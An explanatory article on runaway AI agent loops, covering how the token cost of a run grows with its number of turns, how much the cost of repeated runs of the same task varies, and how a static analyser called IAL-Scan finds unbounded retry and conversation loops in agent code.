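# Runaway agent loops: detecting and explaining agent runs that go far beyond their usual cost and behaviour

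## How an agent run works and why each turn costs more than the last

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has a tool carry it out, and reads the result. The tool might run a command, edit a file, search the web or query a database. The model picks each step after reading the result of the last one, and a task may take anywhere from four steps to several hundred. The operator therefore does not know how many steps a task will take, or what it will cost, until the agent stops.

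A run is everything an agent does from receiving one task to stopping, including the work of any child agents it starts to handle part of the task. A runaway loop is a run that keeps repeating or extending its steps without enough progress to justify them. It can waste a lot of money, and it can also do damage if the agent has access to live systems. Part of the expense is that cost grows faster than run length for every agent, so a run that goes on six times as long costs more than six times as much.

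### One small task

*How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building kit, follows a coding agent through the task "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The program around the model sends it the task, some standing instructions and a list of the tools it may call. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests. The program runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. This exchange is one turn, which consists of a model call, the tool calls it requests and their results.

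On the second turn, the model reads two files, the code and its tests. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then replies with one sentence reporting the fix and calls no tool, which the program treats as the end of the run. Anthropic counts this as four turns, three with tool calls and a final one without. Developers can limit the number of turns or the spend, but the kit sets neither limit by default, so an ordinary run ends when the model stops calling tools.

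The model retains nothing between those calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, therefore resends everything on every turn, including the instructions, the task, all earlier replies and all tool results, with the newest material at the end. The text sent on a given turn is the context. In the small task above, the output of the first test run is sent on turns 2, 3 and 4, although it was of little use after the model had read the files.

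Strands Agents, another agent framework, also accumulates the history from one pass of the loop to the next. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems using OpenHands, which also carried the full history forward unchanged.

### What a turn costs

Providers charge by the token, the unit of text in which they count and bill model use. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page of 10 kB at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters each. Every turn has up to four kinds of token, each with its own price:

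cost of a run = sum over turns of (new input × its price + input written to a cache × its price + input read from a cache × its price + output × its price)

A cache here is the provider's temporary store of processed context. Output is whatever the model generates, including its requests for tools. A Microsoft post about controlling the cost of agents uses a simpler formula, with one price for input and one for output. It shows that the bill depends on the tokens in each call and the number of calls, but it leaves out large price differences between kinds of input. On some current models, writing a token to the cache costs 25 times as much as reading it back. Bai and colleagues give the four-part version. They define new input as total input minus cache reads. If that total includes the tokens written to the cache, their formula charges for those tokens twice, whereas the version above counts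 each token once.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* give these prices for autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The cache write prices are for the shortest lifetime each company offers, five minutes at Anthropic and thirty minutes at OpenAI.

| Model | New input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
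| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (older) | 3.00 | 3.75 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |

GPT-6.2 Astra costs exactly twice as much as Opus 5.5 in every column, so its costs are double the worked figures below, ignoring differences in how the two companies split text into tokens.

### How input grows

Suppose the context holds s tokens on the first turn and each turn adds a tokens, made up of the model's reply and the tool results. On turn t the model then receives s + (t − 1)·a tokens. Adding this up over N turns gives

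total input = N·s + a·(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = N·s + a·N(N − 1)/2

The N·s part grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the other part grows with the square of that number. If each turn adds about the same amount, input grows quadratically, so Bai and colleagues overstate the growth of input in agent tasks when they call it exponential.

Suppose s = 10,000 and a = 2,000. Neither figure is unusually large. Anthropic estimates that its browser tool definitions alone add about 6,600 tokens to a request, and an average web page is more than 2,000 tokens. A run of 20 turns then processes 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 input tokens. A run of 120 turns, six times as long, processes 1,200,000 + 14,280,000 = 15,480,000, which is about 27 times as many.

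In a run of N turns, anything that enters the history on turn t is sent again on each of the N − t turns that follow, so a large result adds the most input when it arrives early in a long run. Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF is about 125,000 tokens. If the agent fetches one on turn 5, the paper adds 1.9 million input tokens by turn 20 and 14.4 million by turn 120, which is nearly as much as everything else in the 120-turn run combined.

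### What caching changes

Prompt caching exploits the fact that each request begins with a copy of the one before. The provider stores its processed form of that opening stretch, and when the next request starts with exactly the same text it reuses the stored work and charges the lower read price. Only the newest exchange needs fresh processing, and the provider stores that too. On the first turn, then, the run writes s tokens to the cache. On every later turn it reads the whole previous context and writes a tokens more. Over N turns:

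cache writes = s + (N − 1)·a

cache reads = (N − 1)·s + a·(N − 1)(N − 2)/2

The two add up to the same total as before. The squared term is still there, but it is now in the cheap column. The figures below work out the example at Opus 5.5 prices, assuming that 500 of the 2,000 tokens added on each turn are model output.

| | 20 turns | 120 turns | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cache writes (tokens) | 48,000 | 248,000 | 5.2 |
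| Cache reads (tokens) | 532,000 | 15,232,000 | 28.6 |
| Input cost without caching | $2.32 | $61.92 | 26.7 |
| Input cost with caching | $0.35 | $4.29 | 12.4 |
| Output cost | $0.20 | $1.20 | 6.0 |
| Total with caching | $0.55 | $5.49 | 10.0 |

Caching takes more than nine-tenths off the input bill of the long run. Six times the turns still costs ten times the money.

With caching, the cost per turn rises only after the second turn. The first turn costs 6 cents because the cache is empty and the whole opening context has to be written to it. The second costs 2.2 cents, and the cost then climbs slowly to 6.9 cents on turn 120. From turn 48 on, re-reading the history costs more than everything new on the turn.

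In real runs, costs rise less evenly because agents don't add exactly 2,000 tokens each turn. Bai and colleagues traced one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 round by round (their word for turns) and found that the cost of cache reads rose steadily while the total cost per round fluctuated. The growing cost of cache reads raises the minimum cost of each turn. The jumps in total cost came in rounds that added new text, such as opening a file, running the tests or writing a script.

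Across all 500 problems, cache reads were the largest item for Sonnet 4.5 in both tokens and dollars at every stage of the work, even though an output token costs 50 times as much as a cache-read token. This may not hold for short runs on newer models. A cache read costs a tenth of the input price on Sonnet 4.5, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2, so on the newer models the history has to grow longer before cache reads become the largest cost.

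The discount is also easy to lose. By default, an Anthropic cache entry lasts five minutes from the start of the request that last used it. If the agent starts a slow test suite on turn 99 and gets the results ten minutes later, the entry has expired. Turn 100 then has to write all 208,000 tokens of context to the cache again, and its input costs $1.04 instead of 5 cents.

Because the match has to be exact from the first token, a change near the top of the context has a similar effect. Switching models or changing the tool definitions mid-run forces one full reprocessing. The worst case is text that changes on every request, such as a timestamp at the start of the instructions. Every request is then charged at the write price for the entire context, and nothing is read from the cache. In the 120-turn example, the input would cost $77.40, more than with no caching.

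On some models, the price per token also rises with the length of the request. For an earlier flagship, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and raises the output rate by half on any request with more than 272,000 input tokens (*GPT-6 Astra*). The example run would pass that threshold on turn 133. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, becomes five times as expensive once a request passes 100,000 tokens, which the example reaches on turn 47. Anthropic counts cached tokens towards that threshold, so caching does not delay the increase. Its larger current models have no such increase.

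### Shorter histories and child agents

The squared term comes from a history that only ever grows, and a program can get rid of it by cutting the history back. The usual method is compaction, in which the model writes a summary and the program puts it in place of the earlier messages. Suppose the program compacts every k turns and the context restarts at b tokens each time. A stretch of k turns then processes k·b + a·k(k − 1)/2 tokens, and N turns process about

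N·b + a·N(k − 1)/2

plus the requests that produce the summaries. For a fixed k this grows in proportion to N. If the example run compacts every 20 turns and each summary takes up 5,000 tokens, so that b = 15,000, then 120 turns process about 4.25 million input tokens, summarisation included. Without compaction the figure was 15.48 million.

With a warm cache, compaction cuts the input by 73 per cent but the bill by only 30 per cent, from $5.49 to about $3.86. Most of the tokens it removes were cheap cache reads, and the agent pays the full output price for each summary and then has to write it into the cache. Anthropic notes that compaction costs the most after a long break, when the cache has expired and the summarising request has to process the entire history as uncached input. The summary may also omit a step that the agent has already taken, which can lead the agent to repeat it.

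Using child agents can also reduce the total number of tokens processed. In Claude Code, a child agent normally starts its own conversation with its own instructions and cache, and only the call that started it and its final result go into the parent's history. If six children take 20 turns each, they process 6 × 580,000 = 3.48 million tokens in total, far less than one agent working for 120 turns. The parent's own turns add to that total, and the task has to divide cleanly. A fork, a child that inherits the parent's whole history, saves less because it starts with a large context, although its first request can read the parent's cache.

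The benefit depends on the child agents stopping. Microsoft estimates the number of model calls in a run as the depth of the loop times the number of agents working in parallel, and each agent's context grows by the formula above. Six child agents that each run for 120 turns process 92.9 million tokens, all of which count toward the cost of the run that started them.

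## How much the cost of the same task varies

An agent given the same task twice rarely takes the same steps. The model's output is partly random, so on one run it may open a different file on turn 3 and act differently from then on because of what it read. The number of turns therefore varies between runs, and so does the cost.

Bai and colleagues measured the differences by having eight models attempt each of 500 problems four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. Each problem includes the project's code and tests for the fix. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2, all of which now have successors.

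One run of a task could use up to 30 times as many total tokens as another run of the same task. On average, though, the most expensive of a model's four runs at a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A few very large gaps would have little effect on this average because it covers 4,000 combinations of model and problem. If 40 of those combinations had a 30-fold gap and the rest had a twofold gap, the average would still be only 2.28.

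Bai and colleagues don't report how many combinations came close to 30, or say explicitly that both runs in the widest pair used the same model. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, takes the figure to describe identical repeats, which is the natural reading. If that reading is wrong, part of the gap comes from a difference between models.

Four runs are also too few to show how often a particular task produces an extreme run. If one run in 100 is extreme, four runs have about a 4 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of including at least one, and it would take 299 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The 16,000 runs together show that extreme runs happen, but not which problems are prone to them. With more repeats of each problem, the widest gap would probably have been larger than 30.

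### Ordinary scatter and extreme runs

Two smaller studies repeated each task more often. Smékal ran the model Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified problems, using twelve descriptions of each problem and three levels of thinking effort, with fifteen runs at every setting. Within a setting, the typical geometric standard deviation of the cost was 1.34, so if a task usually costs $1, about two-thirds of the runs cost between 75 cents and $1.34. Changing the description shifted the average cost but had no measurable effect on this spread.

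For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) wrote 33 tasks and ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on each one, ten times on a tidy version of a codebase and ten times on a messy version. Within a set of ten runs, the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest.

These results agree closely with the average gap in the larger study. If the logarithm of cost follows a bell curve with Smékal's spread, the most expensive of four runs should typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times. The observed ratios were about 2 and 2.5. The ordinary variation in cost therefore appears similar across three studies with different models and agents.

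On the same curve, two runs with a 30-fold gap between them would be nearly 12 standard deviations apart, which would practically never happen. So either some tasks vary far more than the typical one, or the extreme runs involved something that ordinary runs don't, such as a fault that made the agent keep repeating a failed call.

There is good evidence that the cost of some tasks varies far more. On one of Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks, ten runs on the tidy code used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens, and ten runs on the messy code used between 1.8 million and 14.3 million. The largest run used nearly eight times as many tokens as the smallest in both cases, so the variation probably comes from the task. *TokenCast* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting token use, also reports that runs of one task vary more than tenfold in some cases. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment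 in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) attributes the occasional expensive run to random sampling, the path the agent explores, and its attempts to repair earlier mistakes.

Experiments like these tend to cut off the most expensive runs. Smékal stopped every run at 120 turns or $4. The most expensive of the five problems had a median cost of $1.16, so no run of it could cost much more than 3.4 times the median. Trivedi and Schmitt also limited how long each run could take. An agent running without such limits could cost more than either study was able to observe.

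### Where a long run spends its money

Expensive runs are usually long. Among the runs that solved their problem, Smékal found a correlation of 0.95 between the number of turns and the cost, both on logarithmic scales.

Bai and colleagues divided the turns in Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases: setup (10 per cent), exploring the code (30 per cent), fixing it (34 per cent), validating the fix (17 per cent) and closing out (10 per cent). Cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, but not on every turn. In the one run they traced turn by turn, output cost the most when the model planned on turn 1, wrote a test script on turn 17 and summarised its work on turn 31. On turns 10, 23 and 28, the largest cost was new text from files and test results.

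Cache reads don't always make up most of the cost. In Smékal's runs, output was only 2.7 per cent of the tokens but 51 per cent of the cost. Fresh input was another 13 per cent of the cost, which leaves about 36 per cent for cache reads. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* puts the share for cached text at about 59.5 per cent in TraceLab, another study of agent workloads. The split depends on the provider's prices and on how often the cache is hit.

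### What the extra money buys

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost to test whether the more expensive runs succeeded more often. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, the success rate fell among the runs with the most tokens.

Differences in problem difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because the comparison is between runs of the same problem. But the pattern doesn't show that spending more makes a run fail. A wrong approach may cause both the higher cost and the failure, because an agent that starts with one keeps going, while an agent that finds the right fix early stops early. The ranking also cannot show what would have happened if someone had stopped the expensive runs sooner.

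In the more expensive runs, the agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often, which suggests that part of the money went on repeated work. But repetition doesn't prove that a run failed, since programmers also go back to a file after a test fails. On the 230 problems that all eight models solved, about half of the file actions by the models whose runs cost more, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were repeats.

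The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a hard problem may need more reading before anyone could tell that it was too hard to solve. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an earlier evaluation, SWE-Effi, in which failed attempts used on average four times as many resources as successful ones.

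In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between cost and success in security work. They gave four agents ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. For each task, the agent received the source code and an entry point, and had to find a flaw and build an input that crashed the program. Each agent attempted each task once on its own and once with each of four tools meant to reduce cost or guide the search, for 200 runs in total. Every run had a two-hour limit.

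The runs used 777 million tokens, an average of about 3.9 million each. The average per task ranged from about 1.0 million tokens for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a tool that compresses its history to 14.5 million for the agent EnIGMA with a tool that maps which functions call which. These figures are averages over ten tasks, so individual runs varied at least as widely. The study ran each combination of agent, tool and task only once, so it cannot show how much token use would vary if the same run were repeated.

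Without the extra tools, the agents performed as follows. The last column divides the total cost, failures included, by the number of tasks solved.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 10 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
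| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) use a similar measure, output tokens per success, in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*. They point out that a median describes a typical run, but a budget also has to cover failed runs and unusually expensive ones.

Cybench cost nearly six times as much as OpenCode with the same model on the same tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that Cybench and EnIGMA may lose useful context when they cut off old history, and then have to repeat the analysis. The comparison does not isolate that effect, and some of the gap could be chance because each task was run only once.

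Across all 200 runs, finding and understanding code took 43 per cent of the tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took 17 per cent. In 38 runs there was no sign that the agent got a result from testing a candidate input, and all 38 failed. The extra tools did not reliably help. Both runs succeeded and the one with the tool cost less in only 39 of the 160 comparisons with an unaided run.

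### Forecasting the cost of a run

When costs vary this much, an operator would like a warning before the run starts. Bai and colleagues asked each model to forecast its own token use three times for every problem. The agent could inspect the code and run tests, but it had to produce an estimate instead of a fix.

The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even the best forecasts accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation between problems (0.39 squared). For input tokens, which make up most of the total, the highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi-K2. All eight models underestimated how many tokens they would need, especially for input, where the forecasts stayed low even when actual use reached millions of tokens.

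The instructions contained a worked example with its own estimate, which might have pulled the forecasts towards that estimate. Without the example, only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 followed the instructions reliably, and for these two the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21 and the underestimates grew. Forecasting with GPT-5.2 cost less than 6 per cent as much as doing the task, but with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 it cost more than twice as much as the task.

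Human judgement of difficulty is only a rough guide to cost. Bai and colleagues compared the tokens used on each problem with experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need to solve it. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.32. Leaving ties aside, the problem with the longer estimate used more tokens in about 66 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

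Running the task once is far more informative. Smékal predicted the cost of each of the five problems from the other four, with a typical error of 161 per cent. After a single trial run of the new problem, costing 11 cents, the typical error fell to 36 per cent, and the correlation between the predictions and the cost of individual runs rose from 0.08 to 0.72. One run could not help this much if cost were mostly random, so much of the error in the earlier forecasts must have come from not knowing the particular task's usual cost. However, the result rests on one model and five problems, and the method requires paying for a run first.

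A trial run still gives little protection against extreme runs. Smékal had to multiply the forecast by 1.9 to cover the average cost in nine out of ten settings, and a run at 30 times the usual cost would far exceed the increased forecast. *TokenCast* updates its forecast during the run, so it can at least account for an agent that has gone off course. Across four sets of tasks and six models, its average error was 14.5 per cent lower than the strongest competing method's.

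### Spending in everyday use

Companies often know what each employee spends on agents but not what each task costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at the programming-tools company JetBrains for five weeks. Across individual engineers' weekly totals, the 90th percentile was 5.3 times the median and the 10th percentile was one-twentieth of the median. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79 per cent of all tokens.

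The amount of finished work explained little of the variation in spending. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits (saved changes to the code), the 90th percentile of spending was 39 to 240 times the 10th. Most of the variation was between engineers, and the same ones tended to spend the most from week to week.

These ratios are not comparable with the twofold and 30-fold gaps between runs of one task, because a weekly total adds up many runs on different tasks. It can hide one extreme run, and a high total may only mean that the engineer uses agents all day. Long histories may contribute to high spending. In weeks when engineers spent more than expected from their commits, 31 per cent of their model calls came in sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18 per cent in their other weeks.

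JetBrains's records didn't link the calls to tasks. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which task each session was for, so that companies can compare spending with outcomes. An operator also needs this link to work out what a task normally costs.

### When a run counts as an outlier

An outlier run is one that costs many times the median for runs of the same task by the same model and agent version. The median is a better reference than the average because one extreme run barely moves it. If nine runs cost 50 cents each and a tenth costs $15, the average is $1.95 but the median is still 50 cents. The tenth run costs 30 times the median but less than eight times the average.

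Each condition removes a difference that could make a normal run look extreme, or hide an extreme one:

- **Task.** The median costs of Smékal's five problems ranged from 11 cents to $1.16, although all five were bug fixes from the same benchmark.
- **Model.** On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on average. At JetBrains, weeks on a newly released model had about 45 per cent more tokens for the same number of commits.
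- **Agent version.** The nearly sixfold gap between OpenCode and Cybench appeared with the same model on the same tasks. Settings belong here too, since raising Kimi K3's thinking effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost of a problem by between 3.6 and 6.5.

It helps to compare runs by tokens as well as money, because an expired cache entry can raise the bill even when the agent does the same thing.

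How many times the median a run must cost to count as unusually expensive depends on how much the task's cost normally varies. The table below uses the bell curve from earlier to estimate how often an ordinary run would exceed a given multiple of the median. One column uses Smékal's typical spread of 1.34, and the other uses 1.93, which is roughly the spread implied by the tidy-code runs of Trivedi and Schmitt's most variable task.

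| Multiple of the median | Typical task | Highly variable task |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 5 | under 1 in 10 million | 1 in 140 |
| 10 | practically never | 1 in 4,300 |

A run at three times the median would be a strong warning sign on the typical task but quite normal on the variable one. A cut-off of ten times the median would suit both tasks and still catch a run at 30 times. Trivedi and Schmitt used a much tighter rule, dropping any run more than 50 per cent above or below the median of its ten repeats, which removed 9.7 per cent of their runs. The rule is reasonable for steadying an average, but an alarm set at that level would go off far too often.

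Many real tasks happen only once and have no median of their own, so the operator has to group similar tasks, which makes the comparison weaker. Even within SWE-bench Verified, the problem with the highest average token use took about 7 million more tokens than the one with the lowest, so a run can be far above the group's median and still be normal for its own task. Comparing runs with the median can also miss waste that every run shares. If a model always uses an extra 2 million tokens on a problem it cannot solve, none of those runs will stand out from the others.

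An outlier may also be doing useful work. Smékal originally stopped runs at 60 turns, and 112 of them hit that limit. In a rerun with a limit of 120 turns, 108 of the 112 completed successfully. The 60-turn limit had mostly cut off runs that needed more time, particularly those with sparse problem descriptions. A high cost is therefore a reason to examine a run, but telling a hard task from a runaway loop requires looking at the individual turns.

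## Faults in the surrounding program: retries and loops without a limit

A runaway loop can begin in the code around the model, because that code determines whether there is another turn. In the earlier test-fixing task, the run ended when a reply contained no tool call. That rule is an exit, and it depends on the model's output. A bound is a limit that ends a run regardless of the model's output, such as a maximum of 50 turns or $5. A loop with an exit but no bound ends only if the model produces a reply that triggers the exit.

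On most runs the model ends the loop itself, so a missing limit can go unnoticed for months. It matters when a tool returns the same error to every call, or when the model keeps replying in a format that the program cannot read.

### How code keeps a run going

Many programs need the model's reply in a fixed format, such as a plan written as JSON, so that other code can read it. If that code can't read the reply, the program asks the model again. This often works, since the output is partly random and a stray bracket may not recur. But if the mistake is in the instructions or in the code that reads the reply, every attempt can fail, and each one requires a full model call.

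Suppose the context holds 50,000 tokens, each reply is 500 tokens long and each attempt takes ten seconds. At Opus 5.5 prices, the retries cost $7.20 an hour if every attempt reads the context from the cache, and $75.60 an hour if the context is billed as new input every time. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several coding agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. It warns that ten or more agents failing at once could cost over $100 an hour, a figure extrapolated from that one agent.

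A turn limit doesn't always stop a retry loop, because failed attempts may not count as turns. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran an agent built with the framework CrewAI on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that sometimes put a stray bracket in its tool calls. The provider rejected those calls, and CrewAI retried them. All ten runs failed when CrewAI reached its retry limit, before the agent's limit of five iterations could take effect. If CrewAI had not limited retries, the loop could have continued without increasing the turn count.

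Two agents can also keep replying to each other indefinitely. In AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, developers can set up a conversation in which each agent's message becomes the input for another. The conversation ends after a maximum number of turns or when a message meets some condition, such as containing an agreed closing phrase. If the developer sets only the closing phrase, the conversation ends only when an agent writes it. That may never happen if a reviewing agent always finds something else to improve and a writing agent always makes the change.

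Sometimes a program limits an inner loop but not the loop around it. Suppose an agent may take at most 20 turns per attempt, and an outer loop has a second model grade each result and sends it back to the agent until it passes. After 50 attempts of 20 turns each, the run has taken 1,000 turns without any attempt exceeding the limit. At 55 cents per attempt, as in the earlier 20-turn example, the run has cost $27.50, not counting grading.

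Scheduled agents have the same weakness. In a post about Claude Code's loop command, which repeats an instruction at intervals, the user u/procrastinator_eng points out that the turn limit applies to each repetition separately and doesn't limit the number of repetitions. The only built-in limit on repetitions, according to the post, is automatic deletion after seven days. A task that repeats every half hour would run 336 times by then.

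*One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* appears to describe the same developer's experience. The developer had asked Claude to check for proposed code changes every 30 minutes, and the loop ran 46 times in 26 hours. The bill was about $6,000, including a second session left open in the background. At most 52 checks fit into 26 hours, so the loop ran roughly as the developer had set it to. Each check came after the cache had expired, which raised its cost.

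This is one person's unverified account, and the sum is surprisingly large. If all of it had been spent on the loop, each check would have cost about $130, so the second session may account for much of the money.

### Searching code for loops without a bound

A developer can look for these faults before running the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool for this called IAL-Scan. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", which the paper defines as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective bound. A feedback path is a route through the program on which the result of one step leads back to an earlier one. State is whatever the program carries from one pass to the next, usually the message history. A loop counts as infinite if nothing in the code guarantees that it will end, even if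 it eventually does.

IAL-Scan is a static analyser, which examines source code without running it. General static analysers often miss agent loops because the code may contain no visible loop. In the LangGraph framework, for example, a developer declares steps and the connections between them, and the framework repeats the steps.

Hou and colleagues found one of these faults in the open-source project Bisheng, in a function that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. The function repeats while the model's finish reason is either missing or "tool_calls", which indicates a request to use a tool. On each pass, it sends the whole message history to the model. If the reply requests a web search, the function adds the reply and a tool message to the history before the next pass.

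If the reply contains only calls to some other tool, the code executes a "break" statement, which exits only the inner loop over those calls. The outer loop continues and sends the same request again, because the function has added nothing to the history. The function has no limit on the number of passes, the number of tool calls or the time.

IAL-Scan first parses the Python files and records six kinds of item: units such as functions, controllers that govern repetition, calls to models and tools, changes to state, exits, and bounds. In the Bisheng function, it records the outer loop as a controller that depends on model output, the model call as costly, and the addition to the history as growing state. It also records the exit, which the program takes when the model finishes for any other reason, but finds no bound. For code written with a framework, IAL-Scan uses built-in descriptions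 of eight frameworks to work out which steps can follow one another and which part of the program a setting such as a turn limit applies to.

The tool then builds a dependence graph whose nodes are the controllers, the costly calls, the growing state and the units that contain them. The arrows show how execution can move between nodes, for instance when a function calls a model, a framework starts a tool or a loop returns to its beginning.

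To find the cycles, IAL-Scan ignores the exit arrows and looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other. A group of two or more nodes can repeat, and so can a single node with an arrow to itself. In Bisheng, the cycle runs from the model call to the history and back through the outer loop to the model call. IAL-Scan discards cycles that an agent can never reach or that contain nothing costly or growing. It also discards common harmless loops, such as code that fetches a list of results page by page.

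The last part of the static analysis checks whether each remaining cycle has a bound. IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether the cycle continues, which may be a fixed condition, the model's output, a tool result, an error or something outside the program. It then looks for a bound on that controller or on the whole path. A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't cover an outer grading loop, and a limit the developer has disabled doesn't count. A framework's default limit counts if it covers the path. The Bisheng cycle fails the check because its only exit depends on the model.

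Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 in the main experiment) reviews the doubtful cases along with the relevant code. It can remove cases from the list but not add them.

Some of these loops would stop by accident. The Bisheng history grows with each web search, so it would eventually exceed the model's context limit. The provider would then reject the request, and the run would end with an error unless other code caught it and retried. By then, the provider would have charged for many calls with a nearly full context. A loop that sends the same text each time wouldn't reach this limit.

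### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues used IAL-Scan to check 6,549 Python agent projects, all with at least one star (a user's bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The tool reported 74 possible failures. Two of the authors reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 68 (91.9 per cent), in 47 projects.

| Failure pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
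| Tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from a runner, delegated agent or evaluator | 5 | 4 |

One retry failure occurs in the planner of a project called LiteRAG, which asks a model for a plan inside nested loops that repeat until a plan is accepted. The code silently discards parsing errors, and when it rejects a plan it resets the success marker, so both kinds of failure lead back to the same model call. An example in the second row is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns neither a tool call nor any text, the assistant adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on retries.

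Each of the 68 failures is a place in the code where a run could go on without limit. The reviewers confirmed them by reading the code, so the count doesn't show how often real runs get stuck there. An outsider might be able to trigger some of them deliberately, for example by supplying a document that makes a tool fail every time.

LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68. The count isn't adjusted for how many of the scanned projects use each framework, so it doesn't show that these two are more error-prone than others. The six false alarms were all real loops whose limit was hard to find. One relied on a framework's default limit of three iterations, and others had counters outside the loop body.

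The 47 affected projects are about 0.7 per cent of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. To estimate what IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods on the 264 projects where its static analysis had found at least one candidate. In one, Codex examined each project as a whole, and in the other, a plain model read the files one at a time. All three methods used GPT-5.5 and had up to 180 seconds per project.

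| Method | Alerts | Of the 68 confirmed | Average tokens per project | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 | 31 s |
| Codex | 140 | 50 | 141,900 | 116 s |
| Plain model | 183 | 23 | 18,100 | 34 s |

The comparison favours IAL-Scan. The 68 failures came from its own reports, so it could not miss any of them. A check of the other methods' extra alerts confirmed seven more failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Codex also hit the time limit or an error in 75 projects, and the plain model was given only 12,958 of the 34,634 files, many of them cut short. Both might have found more failures with more time and complete files, but most of their alerts were false, and a developer would have to read all of them.

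IAL-Scan depends heavily on the language model that filters candidates in its last step. The static analysis produced the same 340 candidates every time, of which only 68 were confirmed failures. Three runs of the filter with the same settings kept 68, 64 and 60 of those failures, and runs with three other models kept 54, 47 and 41.

This variation makes it hard to tell how much the bound check contributes. Without the check, the number of candidates rose only from 340 to 365, and the tool found 60 of the confirmed failures, as many as in the weakest ordinary run. The built-in knowledge of frameworks has a much clearer effect, since removing it raised false alarms from 6 to 215.

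IAL-Scan also cannot detect a run that makes no progress when the cause is not in the code, and Hou and colleagues exclude such runs from their definition. For example, an agent with a limit of 100 turns might spend 90 of them rereading one file because of the model's behaviour on that run, and its code can still pass every check.

### Overruns that users reported

For a catalogue published in June 2026, Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 entries dating from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns. The other 47 are supporting entries: 28 in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a spending limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a limit, and 5 borderline cases.

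Khan sorts the entries into eight mechanisms. The counts cover all 110, so they include entries in which nobody reported losing money.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the operator cannot see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growth of the context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 | 5 |
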